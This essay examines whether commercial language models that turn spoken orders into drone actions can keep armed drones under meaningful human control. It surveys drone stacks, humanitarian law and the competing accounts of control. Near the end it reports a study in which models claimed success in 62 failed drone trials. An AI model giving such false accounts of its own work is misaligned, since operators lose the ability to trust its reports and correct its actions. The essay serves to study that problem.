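# Meaningful human control when commercial language models interpret orders for drones

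## What is a drone stack, and what does the law ask of those who use armed drones?

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. A person may steer it by radio, software may steer it, or the two may share the steering. Armed forces have used drones for decades to watch the ground and strike targets, and small, cheap ones have become a main weapon in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

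In January 2026 the US Defense Department opened a $100 million contest for software that would let a commander direct a group of drones by voice. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, both best known for chat assistants, are taking part, The Decoder reported. A commercial AI model may therefore interpret a person's orders to a weapon. Much of the debate over autonomous weapon systems (weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator) concerns a demand for meaningful human control. This means roughly that people must understand and influence a use of force enough for it to count as their decision. States have argued about that demand for years in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Whether a spoken order can satisfy it depends partly on how drones work and partly on what the law already requires of the people who use them.

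### The layers of a drone stack

Engineers use the word "stack" for the layers of hardware and software that make a drone work. The bottom layer is the airframe, which consists of the body, motors, propellers, battery, and whatever the drone carries. It limits how far and how long the drone can fly and what load it can carry, but it makes no decisions. A shop-bought camera drone and a drone with an explosive charge can have the same airframe apart from what they carry.

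The next part of the stack is the autopilot, a program that runs on a small onboard computer. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, lists its sensors, which include motion sensors, a compass, a barometer and a satellite positioning receiver. The autopilot uses their readings to estimate the drone's position and tilt, and it adjusts the motors to hold or change them. It determines how the drone reaches a point but has no information about who or what is there. The same PX4 code also runs boats, rovers and submarines.

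Perception software interprets the camera's picture. In PX4's typical layout, it runs on a second onboard computer, usually under Linux, for which much computer-vision software already exists. On a civilian drone, it distinguishes a tree to avoid from a cyclist to follow. On an armed drone, it may determine whether a shape is a tank. It may also steer the drone into that tank in the last stretch of flight, often after the radio link has failed, which is called terminal guidance.

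The radio link carries position and video down to the operator and commands up to the drone. A person can change their mind about an order only while the link works, and jamming is routine in war. DroneDJ (2026) noted in its coverage of the Pentagon contest that drones that must work together under interference need a lot of onboard processing power and have to operate semi-independently. Once the link is lost, a drone can act only on what people gave it beforehand and what its own sensors pick up.

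Mission planning turns a purpose into a list of tasks, such as flying to certain points at a set height, photographing a field, and returning when the battery runs low. A hobbyist does this by clicking on a map. With several drones, someone or something must also divide the work among them.

The last part of the stack is the operator's screen, or ground control station. CoopRobo's *Basic Concepts*, an introduction for PX4 users, describes it as an application on the ground that exchanges data with the aircraft and lets people control it. The same program often does the mission planning. An operator can hardly judge what the screen leaves out.

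Civilians can buy or download nearly all of a drone stack. Dronecode, a Linux Foundation project, publishes an open stack that covers flight control, hardware, ground stations, messaging and developer tools. The parts that stay military are mostly the warhead, its fuse, jam-resistant radios and perception software trained on weapons.

### Civilian parts in a war

Technology is dual-use if its makers build it for civilians or sell it to them, and armed forces can use it too. A clear example is Operation Spider's Web of 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in modified shipping containers on trucks and used them to attack four airbases, according to It's FOSS, in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. These were FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching the view from the drone's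 own camera. Chatham House, in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), said they were probably adapted from commercial models.

Their navigation relied on ArduPilot, a free autopilot that hobbyists have used for nearly twenty years. Its co-creator Chris Anderson commented under footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," as quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. According to Ukrainian reports, the attack destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. The number is somewhat uncertain because some retellings, such as Scroll.media's *Spider’s Web*, count all 41 as destroyed.

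ArduPilot kept the drones on their paths, the same job it would do for a drone over a farm. Other layers of the stack supplied the military purpose. Chatham House cites reports that Ukraine had used AI to prepare the drones to hit the bombers' weak spots, with old Russian aircraft in museums as training data. A dual-use component can be used in a weapon without any change to its civilian code.

Military lawyers use "dual-use" differently. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) applies the term to possible targets, such as airports or electrical systems, that serve both civilians and armed forces. Here the term concerns what a force may attack rather than where a weapon's parts came from.

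### Where a language model could sit

A general-purpose language model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks, such as summarising a report, translating a letter or writing computer code. Its developers train it on a wide range of text, and often images, instead of writing rules for each task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a model is a large network of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes, until it has learned useful patterns from the data. Given a piece of text, the trained model produces a likely continuation, bit by bit.

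This makes a language model unlike an autopilot. An engineer can find the line of code that makes a drone turn for home when its battery runs low, but no comparable line determines how a model interprets "the far side of the village". The same report notes that current systems sometimes fabricate information and produce flawed code, and that developers can reduce such failures but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

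A language model could do three jobs in a drone stack. It could interpret orders by turning ordinary language into instructions that drone software can execute (the translation step). It could plan missions, working out which drones go where and when. Or it could choose targets. Interpreting orders sounds the most modest of these, and it is the role that OpenAI has reportedly accepted. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that the company's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). According to The Decoder, xAI is working across the whole project.

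The boundary is harder to maintain than it seems. Suppose a commander says, "Search the woods east of the bridge and hit any rocket launchers you find." The order does not specify how far east to search, how long to search, how many attacks to make, or what should make the drones stop. The software needs a value for each of these order parameters, and the model can either ask the commander or fill them in itself. If it fills in the area and the duration, it has done some of the mission planning. If it turns "rocket launchers" into a category for the perception software to look for, and that category also includes lorries loaded with pipes, it has helped choose targets, whatever its formal role.

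Having more drones makes this worse. An order to forty drones does not contain forty sets of instructions, so something has to divide the work among them. DroneDJ similarly says that turning a spoken order into coordinated action by dozens or hundreds of machines is far more complex than programming one to follow a fixed path. NextGen Defense lists both interpreting voice or text commands and fusing data to coordinate the entire fleet among the requirements for "Orchestrator", the software the Pentagon wants. A model meant only to interpret orders stays in that role only if the order already sets the parameters, or if other software and people set them before the drones act.

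### The targeting cycle

Armed forces normally go through several steps between an order and a strike. NATO's doctrine sets out a cycle of six phases. The commander states objectives and gives guidance. Staff then develop targets, which includes checking with legal advisers that an attack would be lawful and placing each validated target on a list. They analyse which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it. Units plan and carry out the missions, and afterwards staff assess the results, including civilian casualties.

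That is the pattern for deliberate targeting, which is used against targets a force already knows about. Dynamic targeting is used against targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and follows a quicker sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. "Fix" means establishing exactly what and where the target is. In the "target" step, staff check the rules of engagement and the estimate of harm to civilians, and an authorized person gives final approval.

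How much a language model matters depends on the stage of this process at which the order is given. A commander who sends a drone to one building on an approved list leaves little to interpret. The order about the woods leaves finding, fixing and perhaps approval to the stack. NATO's rules for restricted targets (lawful targets that commanders may attack only under certain conditions) show how precise staff expect each other to be. Each restriction must include how it limits the attack, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Omitting any of these details when translating an order changes the order.

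### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought. Its main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but the core rules also bind states as customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) concluded from state practice, in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, that proportionality is customary law in both international and non-international conflicts. In *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, they also list the duty to take precautions as a customary rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the law on attacks in similar terms.

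Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An operator may strike a tank in a field but not the farmer's tractor next to it. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can therefore become a target and later stop being one. The Protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. NATO's doctrine repeats the presumption, but the United States entered a reservation against it on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. The disagreement affects what drone software should do when the perception system returns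 "possibly a launcher".

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, a commander may not destroy an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sentry on its roof. The treaty sets no numerical limit or ratio for weighing harm against advantage. NATO forces use a formal method to estimate collateral damage, but under the doctrine it aids the commander's judgement and does not replace it.

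Precautions put the other two rules into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. For example, an operator who sees a school bus pull up beside the target breaks off the attack. The duty to cancel or suspend makes the radio link legally significant, because an operator who loses contact with a drone cannot call it off.

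Article 57 of the Protocol places the duties of verification and choice on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers disagree about whether those words require humans to do the analysis, and some read the article as prescribing checks that a machine might one day perform just as well. On either reading, a commander who verified one target has not verified a different one that a faulty translation put in its place. Article 36 requires an earlier step, the weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

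### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss human control of weapons often refer to "the loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to a strike. The usual definitions come from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

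DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop these labels, and his objections are good. One is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then finds the aircraft with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to launch, but not if it is drawn around the guidance. Orders to drones raise the same problem. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, whereas a vendor could describe the same person as in it.

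The labels also set no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop. The US Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, comes close to this. An operator authorises each engagement, but in so short a time that some critics regard the human as out of the loop. Requiring a button-press for every shot would not solve the problem. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that meaningful human control concerns the processes and rules by which people govern a weapon, and that it never meant direct physical control.

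DiNapoli's most telling case for language models is a naval accident that involved no weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Control of the steering had moved from one console to another without anyone intending it, and the crew, all of whom were in the loop, did not understand what had happened in time. A model that interprets orders is also an interface between people and a machine, and a commander can be just as wrong about what it has passed on.

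## What does meaningful human control require?

UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, credits a small British non-profit called Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". The group, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, developed the idea in briefing papers for diplomats at the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014, and some governments soon took it up. At one early meeting, five European governments, including those of Germany and Norway, firmly backed a rule that humans must control each attack, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined a "killer robot" as a weapon that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

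The phrase "meaningful human control" probably spread because it left so much open. Article 36 (2016) presented it as a way to structure the debate, which is useful to diplomats but gives engineers and commanders no criteria to check. Most later work is an attempt to supply such criteria.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for that year's Geneva talks, derived the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Few people in the debate reject either premise, but they disagree about the cases between these two extremes.

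### Control over each attack

Roff and Moyes (Moyes runs Article 36) list several requirements for meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Reliability includes failing gracefully, and transparency means that an operator can find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted as it did. The user needs accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. Someone must start the weapon while that information is still accurate. There must also be a way to intervene in time, though Roff and Moyes allow that another system or process might do this. People must also know that they will answer for what happens.

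Most of these requirements would apply equally to a chemical plant, but the one about the level of control is specifically military. Roff and Moyes want humans to control each "attack" in the legal sense, at the tactical level. They infer from the wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, that the drafters had humans in mind and expected them to use their judgement attack by attack. A general who approves a campaign has not judged each attack within it. On this reading, an autonomous weapon must not proceed from one attack to the next unless a human has judged the new attack and ordered the weapon to proceed.

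The rule's weak point is the word "attack", whose limits Roff and Moyes admit nobody has defined in practical terms. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and lawyers have not settled how close together the objects must be or how long the attack may last. A commander could therefore formally satisfy the rule by calling an afternoon of hunting targets across a district "one attack". Roff and Moyes would object that a larger area and a longer time make the outcome harder to predict, so this commander no longer knows enough to judge it. That seems right, but it implies that control depends on the commander's knowledge, and that counting attacks is only a rough way of protecting that knowledge.

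In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre emphasised what operators need to know. On their account, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre also rule out pressing a button by reflex, but unlike Roff and Moyes they do not generally require that operators be able to intervene after launch, because they based their standard on existing weapons, and some of these, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled once fired.

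On this view, delay still weakens control. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control over a projectile depends partly on how long the decision takes to have its effect, and on what could change in the meantime. A shell lands soon after someone fires it, but a drone may circle over a town for hours before it strikes, and conditions on the street below will change in that time.

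### Tracking and tracing

The most exact account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from a theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go out to help someone they see in need across the street has a mechanism that does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's mechanism may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

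They call the requirement of responding to reasons "tracking". To be under meaningful human control, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For a system that checks a target for children, this gives two conditionals:

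- If children were present, the system would report children.
- If no children were present, the system would not report children.

The system's behaviour must also respond to the commander's reasons. If the facts changed in a way that gave the commander a reason to call off the strike, the system's behaviour would have to change too.

The conditionals matter because a good test record can hide a failure of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting system with the same defect could pass every trial on a range and still not be under anyone's control.

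"Tracing" replaces the requirement that the mechanism be one's own. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these conditions:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame them, or react morally in other ways, because of those effects and their own role.

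Tracing requires that the same person understand the machine's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Programmers may know the limits but assume that the machine's use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. No one then satisfies tracing, even though everyone is competent in their own way and nobody intends harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

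Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is looser than Roff and Moyes's in one respect. It does not require a human decision shortly before each attack, although the philosopher Peter Asaro and others do. People can exercise control from a distance in space and time, and the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. Roorda had argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures already have enough control over an autonomous weapon, because they will use it only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the general idea but doubt that present procedures are enough. On top of everything else, a commander would have to weigh the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance of enemy tampering, the staff's ability to switch it off and the operators' training, and being obliged to understand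 all this does not ensure that the commander will.

A serious difficulty for the account is deciding whose reasons count. An operator may want a lorry destroyed while the government that sent the operator wants civilians spared. A system that follows the operator's reasons perfectly may then fail to follow the government's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as proximal tracking without distal tracking. It also discusses an argument that the reasons must be normative, meaning that they actually count in favour of an action rather than merely motivate the person in charge. That argument conflicts with a case in the original paper, in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks her (bad)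 reasons and she is plainly responsible for the crime. If only normative reasons count, the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

Their answer seems better for weapons, because a concept that stops applying whenever someone commits a war crime is little help in finding who committed it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, likewise says the concept's purpose is to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible. On the engineering side, *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that tracking and tracing are high-level requirements, and that nobody had yet described general system properties that would put them into practice.

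### Control by an organisation, and control by limits

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces choose targets, argued in 2019 that even in ordinary air strikes, control belongs to the whole targeting process rather than to the single commander with a single weapon that all these accounts most easily bring to mind. A pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that someone else supplied. Other people will have identified the target, chosen the bomb, estimated the civilian harm and given legal advice. If the pilot alone had to have meaningful control, many routine strikes would fail the test. In Ekelhof's view, each person must do their part properly, the machine must fit into the process, and planners must have accounted for the setting before takeoff.

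Ekelhof's account seems accurate as a description of modern air forces, and it makes Roff and Moyes's focus on the tactical level look too narrow. But it brings back the problem of the programmers and the commanders, because when twenty people each hold one piece of the decision, perhaps none of them understands the whole. The account therefore also needs something like tracing.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, is more practical than the philosophical accounts. It describes three kinds of control. Forces can limit the weapon's types of target and the area and duration of its operation. They can control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by setting up exclusion zones. They can also arrange the interaction between human and machine so that a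 trained person supervises the weapon and can step in. The three work in combination, so a commander with a poor view of the scene would need tighter limits on area and time. On this account, a person can exercise much of their control before launch, provided the limits hold afterwards.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders draw up "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system. It also raises the possibility that "command" might be a better word than "control" for what humans can keep over fast-moving machines. Whether the proposal works depends on how well people can foresee the circumstances the system will face.

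Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian lawyer and a philosopher of science, think limits set in advance are usually not enough, whereas Ekelhof and the SIPRI–ICRC report accept that good planning can compensate for a missing human decision. They want a human to catch the machine's failures, be accountable for the result, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision about life and death. Their approach is "differentiated" because the necessary control varies with the mission, the environment and the machine's abilities. At the strictest level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At intermediate levels, a program proposes targets for a human to choose from or approve, or selects one and gives a human a short time to veto it. At the least strict level, the program selects and attacks targets without human involvement. They would make the stricter levels the default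 and let states agree on exceptions, chiefly for defensive weapons that shoot at incoming munitions.

### The accounts applied to an old weapon

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is a good test because it uses no modern AI. It detects radar transmitters and destroys them by flying into them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own definition, because no operator picks the individual radar.

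Two hypothetical crews, both well trained, each launch a Harpy that they cannot call back. The first Harpy searches for twenty minutes over empty desert where staff have located an air-defence battery. The second searches for several hours over a populated coast where the enemy has put radars beside housing. The verdicts below come from applying each account to these two launches.

| Account | Empty desert, twenty minutes | Populated coast, several hours |
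| --- | --- | --- |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably passes, if a built-in time limit counts as intervention | Fails: the commander's information goes stale |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Fails: the commander knows too little to judge legality |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes, with a doubt about tracking | Fails tracking |
| Ekelhof | Passes if the staff did their work | Almost certainly fails, since planning cannot settle where the strike will fall |
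| SIPRI and ICRC | Passes: tight limits make up for the lack of supervision | Fails |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails unless states agree on an exception | Fails |

Five of the six accounts therefore object to a way of using the Harpy, and only one objects to the weapon itself. Much of the public argument about "banning killer robots" treats these two objections as one.

The Harpy responds to radio emissions, while the commander's reason is to destroy an enemy radar without killing bystanders. In the desert, responding to emissions serves that reason because no bystanders are there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this kind of solution, and give the example of separate lanes that keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. But if a family's car broke down next to the radar, the Harpy would still dive. Whether it tracks the commander's reasons depends on how many such possibilities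 one must consider. The theory requires only responsiveness on "a sufficient number of occasions", so someone has to decide how many are sufficient.

The case also shows a limit of Roff and Moyes's rule against moving from one attack to another. A single Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it can never break the rule. But thirty Harpies launched together over the same coast could hit thirty scattered radars under one order. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether it counts as one attack or thirty.

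### The American alternative

American policy refers to "human judgment" rather than "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

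The 2023 provisions around that phrase are more specific. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from the operator. The interface must make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit it. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

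The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, according to War on the Rocks. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or environment can require a new review. Several classes are exempt, including a ship's close-in gun that shoots down missiles under an operator's supervision, because it defends a crewed vessel and targets objects rather than people. A new weapon like the Harpy would need senior review if the department classed it as autonomous.

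US officials have deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. In a 2016 statement summarised by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgement changes with the environment. A US paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level suits every case. The same paper has a better argument for preferring "judgment" to "control", which is that an operator could control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement, approving each recommended strike by reflex. War on the Rocks also gives operational reasons for policy to stress the judgement people exercise before they deploy a weapon. It expects American forces in the Indo-Pacific to fight without reliable communications, and argues that talk of a "loop" suggests continuous oversight that even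 conventional weapons lack.

The argument about reflexive approval is sound, but it does not count against meaningful human control, because the word "meaningful" is there to exclude such approval. Roff and Moyes began from the same case. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, preferred "control" to "judgment" because "judgment" is more passive. A commander can judge well and still have no influence on what the weapon does.

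The directive's flexibility also leads informed readers to disagree about what it requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the reissued directive kept the ambiguities of the 2012 version. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it. War on the Rocks emphasises authorisation before launch. Nobody can override a drone that has lost its radio link, so whether such a drone meets the standard depends on which reading is used.

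Congress may settle the matter. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, fail safely into manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If those requirements became law, the American standard would be quite close to Roff and Moyes's list, whatever the two sides called it.

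### Objections

Critics often object that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. Roff and Moyes reply that diplomats fixate on the word "meaningful", which only indicates that states still have to work out what form of control is necessary. That was a fair defence of the phrase in 2016, but it concedes that the phrase alone does not specify what control is required. A better reply is that the accounts behind the phrase do rule things out, and under all of them the Harpy over the populated coast lacks meaningful human control. They are vague about how much knowledge or responsiveness is enough, but the rule of proportionality is also vague, and commanders apply it without a fixed ratio. The American wording, "appropriate levels", is at least as vague, so the objection gives no reason to prefer it.

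The objection that meaningful human control adds nothing to IHL is harder to answer. Horowitz and Scharre found two schools of thought, one treating it as a new principle and the other as a description of what the law already requires. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners but says they rest on one legal foundation. If commanders must already verify targets, weigh civilian harm and call off unlawful attacks, a further demand for control might seem unnecessary.

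Roff and Moyes answer that the legal terms can stretch. As weapons cover more ground for longer, forces may call larger and larger operations a single "attack", and comply with every rule while the humans know less and less about where force will fall. A separate requirement of control would work against this. The danger is real, but the answer would be stronger if they could define an attack, because without a definition lawyers have a reason to object when forces stretch the term but no way to tell how far is too far. The other answer is that people also want control for reasons other than law. Someone who thinks it wrong to let a machine decide to kill will still think so when the machine complies with IHL. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems* reports that states broadly agreed in 2016 on retaining human control, whether on legal, ethical or military grounds.

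The remaining objection is that a serious requirement would forbid weapons that armed forces have long accepted, such as the close-in gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft near a ship. This objection applies to anyone who, like Asaro, demands a human decision shortly before every attack, because missiles can arrive too fast for that. Most other accounts would not forbid the gun. A supervisor can switch it off, and the crew know what is in the sky around them better than most commanders know a battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini make an explicit exception for it. The ICRC, whose position *Meaningful human command* summarises, wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and apply force to people, and that ban would not cover a gun for shooting down missiles.

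Roff and Moyes also ask how far present practice should shape future expectations, since control over existing weapons is already limited. Long use is weak evidence that a practice is acceptable. If hours of unsupervised searching over a populated coast are unacceptable under an account of meaningful human control, the Harpy's thirty years in service are no reason to change that account.

### Conditions the accounts share

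The accounts differ over whether one person must meet all the conditions, how close to the strike the human decision must come, and whether someone must be able to intervene after launch. With those disagreements left open, they support a common minimum:

- An identifiable person, or a group whose members know their parts, makes a conscious decision to use force.
- The people who decide know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and what they know is still true when the weapon strikes.
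- The weapon does what they intend, for the reasons they intend, and realistic testing supports that expectation.
- Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks keep the weapon within what those people have considered.
- A person can stop the attack, or the limits are tight enough to end it before circumstances change much.
- Someone who understands what the system can do also accepts that they will answer for the result.

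## How does a language model turn an order into drone actions, and how often does it get the order wrong?

A person who gives a drone an order in ordinary language controls it only if the drone does what the person meant. When a language model interprets the order, that depends on how accurately the model translates it into drone actions.

Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm cannot reach a driver and tells a drone, "Find the white lorry on the north road and follow it." A colleague would know roughly what to do, but the drone needs a stretch of road to search, a way to recognise the lorry, a height, a distance to keep and a time to stop. The dispatcher has given it little of this, so other parts of the system must supply the rest.

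### One order from microphone to drone

A speech recogniser turns the spoken order into text. "The north road", meaning whichever road runs north, sounds exactly like "the North Road", which may be a name on the map, and the recogniser must output one or the other. If the dispatcher speaks a language other than English, software may also translate the order into English. Later steps cannot recover a word that was transcribed or translated wrongly. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) tested two speech-translation models across nine European languages. The models took about 4 and 5 seconds per command, and both scored around 0.5 on a scale of word overlap with a reference translation, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are not error rates, because a good translation can score low if it uses different words from the reference.

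The language model then works out what the words refer to. "It" presumably means the lorry and not the road. "The white lorry" implies that there is only one. Freestone's paper for the Australian Army, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, explains that speakers leave such details to context, which listeners share and machines may not. If there are two white lorries on the road, the model can ask the dispatcher which one they mean or pick one itself. It also has to find values for the search area, following distance and duration, which the order doesn't specify. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model may invent a constraint or misread a map description at this stage, before any route exists.

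The model fills in some of the missing values from general knowledge it learned in training. In *TACOS*, Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera (2025) asked their system to look for a lost dog in the most likely places first, and it chose the parks over the business district. Other values are defaults that developers set in advance. In *UAVGENT*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that flies a group of drones in a grid if the user names no shape, and two metres apart if the user gives no spacing, so the drones may fly at a spacing the user never thought about.

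The model writes its interpretation as a structured plan that other software can process. For the dispatcher's order, the plan might be to fly to the start of the road, search along it, and track the lorry once it appears. The dispatcher didn't specify what the drones should do when they find the lorry. In UAVGENT, a search ends when any drone gets within sensing range of the target, and all the drones then gather around it. That makes sense for a missing hiker, but a dispatcher with six drones might have wanted five of them to return to base.

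Before the drone flies, the plan should pass through a validator, which is rule-based software that rejects a model's output if it falls outside a permitted set of actions or limits. *PEACE* (2026) describes one that rejects plans in the wrong format, plans that break a mission rule, and any action that would take the drone above its altitude limit or across a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross). The validator does not supply details missing from the order, but it limits how bad the resulting plan can be if something else supplies them wrongly.

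The autopilot then flies the plan, and perception software looks for a white lorry. In evening light, the software may pick a grey one. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026), a design proposal without test results, uses the order "follow the red sedan" to distinguish three errors. The language model may misinterpret the words, the vision software may track the wrong car, or the planner may put the drone in the wrong place. If one large model does all three jobs, an operator who sees the drone go wrong cannot tell which error occurred. Krishnan and Ting therefore propose a separate component for each job.

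Finally, the drone sends back its position and status, and the model reports to the dispatcher, sometimes incorrectly. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) introduces DroneServer, software that lets a language model fly drones by calling functions, and compares the models' reports with the flight records. Of 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and the model reported success in 62 of those.

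The researchers traced 28 of the 62 false reports to messages from their own server. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim. Of the 28 messages, five were wrong and 23 were true but easy to misinterpret, usually because the server had returned "success" when it accepted a movement command, before the drone had moved. A dispatcher who hears that the drone is following the lorry may therefore know only that the drone accepted an instruction to follow something.

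### Four designs for the translation step

The most cautious design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of functions. TACOS has five: take off, go to a point, start tracking a target, stop tracking, and land. One language model, the Coordinator, turns the order into a list of tasks. Another, the Supervisor, repeatedly checks where the drones are and decides which of them does what next. Conventional control software carries out each function, so neither model steers the drones. Both would be far too slow to steer, because the Coordinator took about nine seconds on average to respond and the Supervisor about six.

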